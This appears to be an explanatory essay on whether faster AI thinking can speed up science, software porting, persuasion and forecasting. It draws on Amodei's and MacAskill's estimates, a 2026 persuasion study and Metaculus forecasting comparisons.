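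The machine could think of general relativity, but it couldn't learn from the apple that the theory is right. For an apple that falls one metre on Earth, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are about a billionth of a metre, and a webcam can barely resolve a millimetre. The machine would need other observations, such as Mercury's orbit, which takes 88 days however fast the observer thinks.

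### Experiments that nobody can hurry

Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". In his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading all existing research and thinking about it. That would also require more experiments, which take time because cells need time to grow and age.

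By Amdahl's law, the part of a project that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If half of a ten-year project consists of waiting for experiments, a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast does the other half in about four hours, but the whole project still takes five years, which is only twice as fast.

But a better thinker may need fewer experiments. Suppose one of 1,024 chemicals causes an effect, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time would take about 43 years on average. Mixing half of them together, checking for the effect, and repeating this with whichever half contains the cause would take only ten months. If each test gives only a yes or no, no strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests. So Kelly is right that thought can't replace experiments, but people now do more experiments than the minimum.

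In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tries to estimate how these effects balance out. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then lists five things that would limit what it could do:

- The outside world has its own speed, which applies to cells, animals, hardware and conversations with people.
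- Some data doesn't exist yet. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic. If small errors double every day, measurements that are a thousand times more precise allow a forecast only ten days longer.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow things down, as in clinical trials.
- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

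He thinks intelligence will eventually find ways around some of these limits, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with faster tests in a dish. In biology, he estimates that AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these are tools, such as better microscopes or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many also came later than necessary. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, he thinks a large number of brilliant researchers working in parallel could make them ten times as often.

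He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one, even though the first is at least as fast. He believes that experiments have a fixed delay and that researchers must repeat them a certain number of times. With more intelligence, researchers can run more projects in parallel over a decade, but they can't fit such a sequence of experiments into one year.

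Slow clinical trials seem to be a problem for this forecast, but Amodei argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months. A large effect wouldn't speed up trials of ageing treatments much, because the benefit may take decades to appear, and Amodei accepts that researchers would need a quicker measure of whether such drugs work.

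These are educated guesses, as he admits, and his company sells AI. He measures the AI's output by what human biologists would have done without it, so his "compressed 21st century" means getting the same results sooner, not getting results that humans never could. But a cure in 2035 could save a patient who would otherwise die in 2040, and a cure in 2100 would come too late.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse get a similar result from growth rates. They estimate that the amount of research AI systems can do is growing about 25-fold each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If human effort grew by 4% a year, it would be about 50 times as large after a century. In the simplest growth model, fitting that century of research into a decade would require total effort to be ten times today's level at the start and 500 times today's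 level at the end.

If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year from the point where it equaled human effort, it would reach 500 times human effort in about two years. Chips and electricity would run short before long, but the growth would only need to last those two years. The weaker part of the argument is its assumption that a lack of thinking is what holds research back. In a field where researchers spend most of their time waiting for results, 500 times as much thinking might help very little.

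### Half a million lines of code

Programmers rarely have to wait for natural processes, so the effect of speed should be clearest in software. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used AI to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Porting software means rebuilding it in another form, usually in a different programming language. The job came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days.

That is almost 49,000 lines a day. On the rough assumption that a programmer writes 100 finished lines a day, the same port would take one person about 24 years, or 24 people about a year. People have done many ports like this, so the difference was in time and money. This kind of work was also easy to speed up, because the old program already determined what the new one should do, and programmers could compare the two.

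Even so, the shorter time may change what people decide to do. The original hardly changes in 11 days, but if a port takes a year, others will keep improving the original and the team will have to copy each change, so many firms would never start.

### Are people already near the limit?

Speed can't improve a result that is already as good as possible. The AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence has a similar limit. In posts quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, he compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, so that beyond some point each improvement is tiny. He accepts that individual people haven't quite reached that point, but Yudkowsky thinks even Einstein was nowhere near it.

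In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance plays such a large part in both that people are already close to the best possible performance.

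### Persuasion at 294 words a reply

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them. The exchanges lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

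| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them trained with the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This improved their effect by only one point, which could have been chance.

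In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether speed explained the difference. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and started in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the trained debaters and made only about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true.

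The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can write before the other person leaves. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word reply takes more than eight minutes, and six take 52 minutes. A person with unlimited time could write the same replies, but few people would wait for them.

A team of ten debaters might overcome this by preparing hundreds of paragraphs and pasting in whichever fitted. The experiment didn't allow pasting, which Hackenburg and colleagues say may have slowed people down. Friends, doctors or people speaking face to face might also do better than strangers who send text. Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

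These results are strong evidence against the idea that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion by text. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because changing your mind about a policy isn't acting against your interests, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is at most a very mild case of doing so.

### Forecasting

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, holds the Metaculus Cup three times a year. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among the hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

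The Cup rewards speed as well as judgement, because the most points go to forecasters who are closest to the truth for longest. A program can read the news and update every forecast all day, which most people don't have time to do. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches.

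A stricter comparison exists. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave 99 identical questions to ten professional forecasters and to the ten best AI systems from a larger tournament, and combined each group's answers. The systems couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The scores count each forecast at a single moment, so constant updating brings no advantage. Zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

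| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference is far too small to separate from luck. But four of the ten professionals each beat every AI system. Adding more systems didn't help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker ones worsened the combined forecast.

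The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July using a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024, so it estimated how they would do on newer questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting therefore still holds, but the AI systems had been far behind people a year earlier. The best checkers players turned out to be close to perfect play, and if human forecasters are similarly close to the limit of accuracy, the systems should stay roughly level with them. If they aren't, the systems should pull ahead, as they did in Go. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The comparison also overstates how well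 people forecast unaided, since many good forecasters now use AI for research.

When a decision can't wait, speed matters even if two forecasts are equally accurate. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from the AI company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A government with an hour to decide could use only the AI forecast. With a week, it could get about a thousand AI forecasts, one for each variation of its plan.

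Those extra forecasts are useful only if AI is good at predicting what would happen under different plans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did much worse on such conditional questions in tests about a year earlier, and that experts still thought them worse than superforecasters.

Long-range forecasts are even harder to assess. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether colds will be half as common in the United States by 2040. After five minutes and at least 16 websites, the system gave a 7% chance. Nobody can score that forecast until 2040, and even then one outcome will be little evidence of whether 7% was right. Researchers will need many such forecasts, most of which will also take years to resolve.
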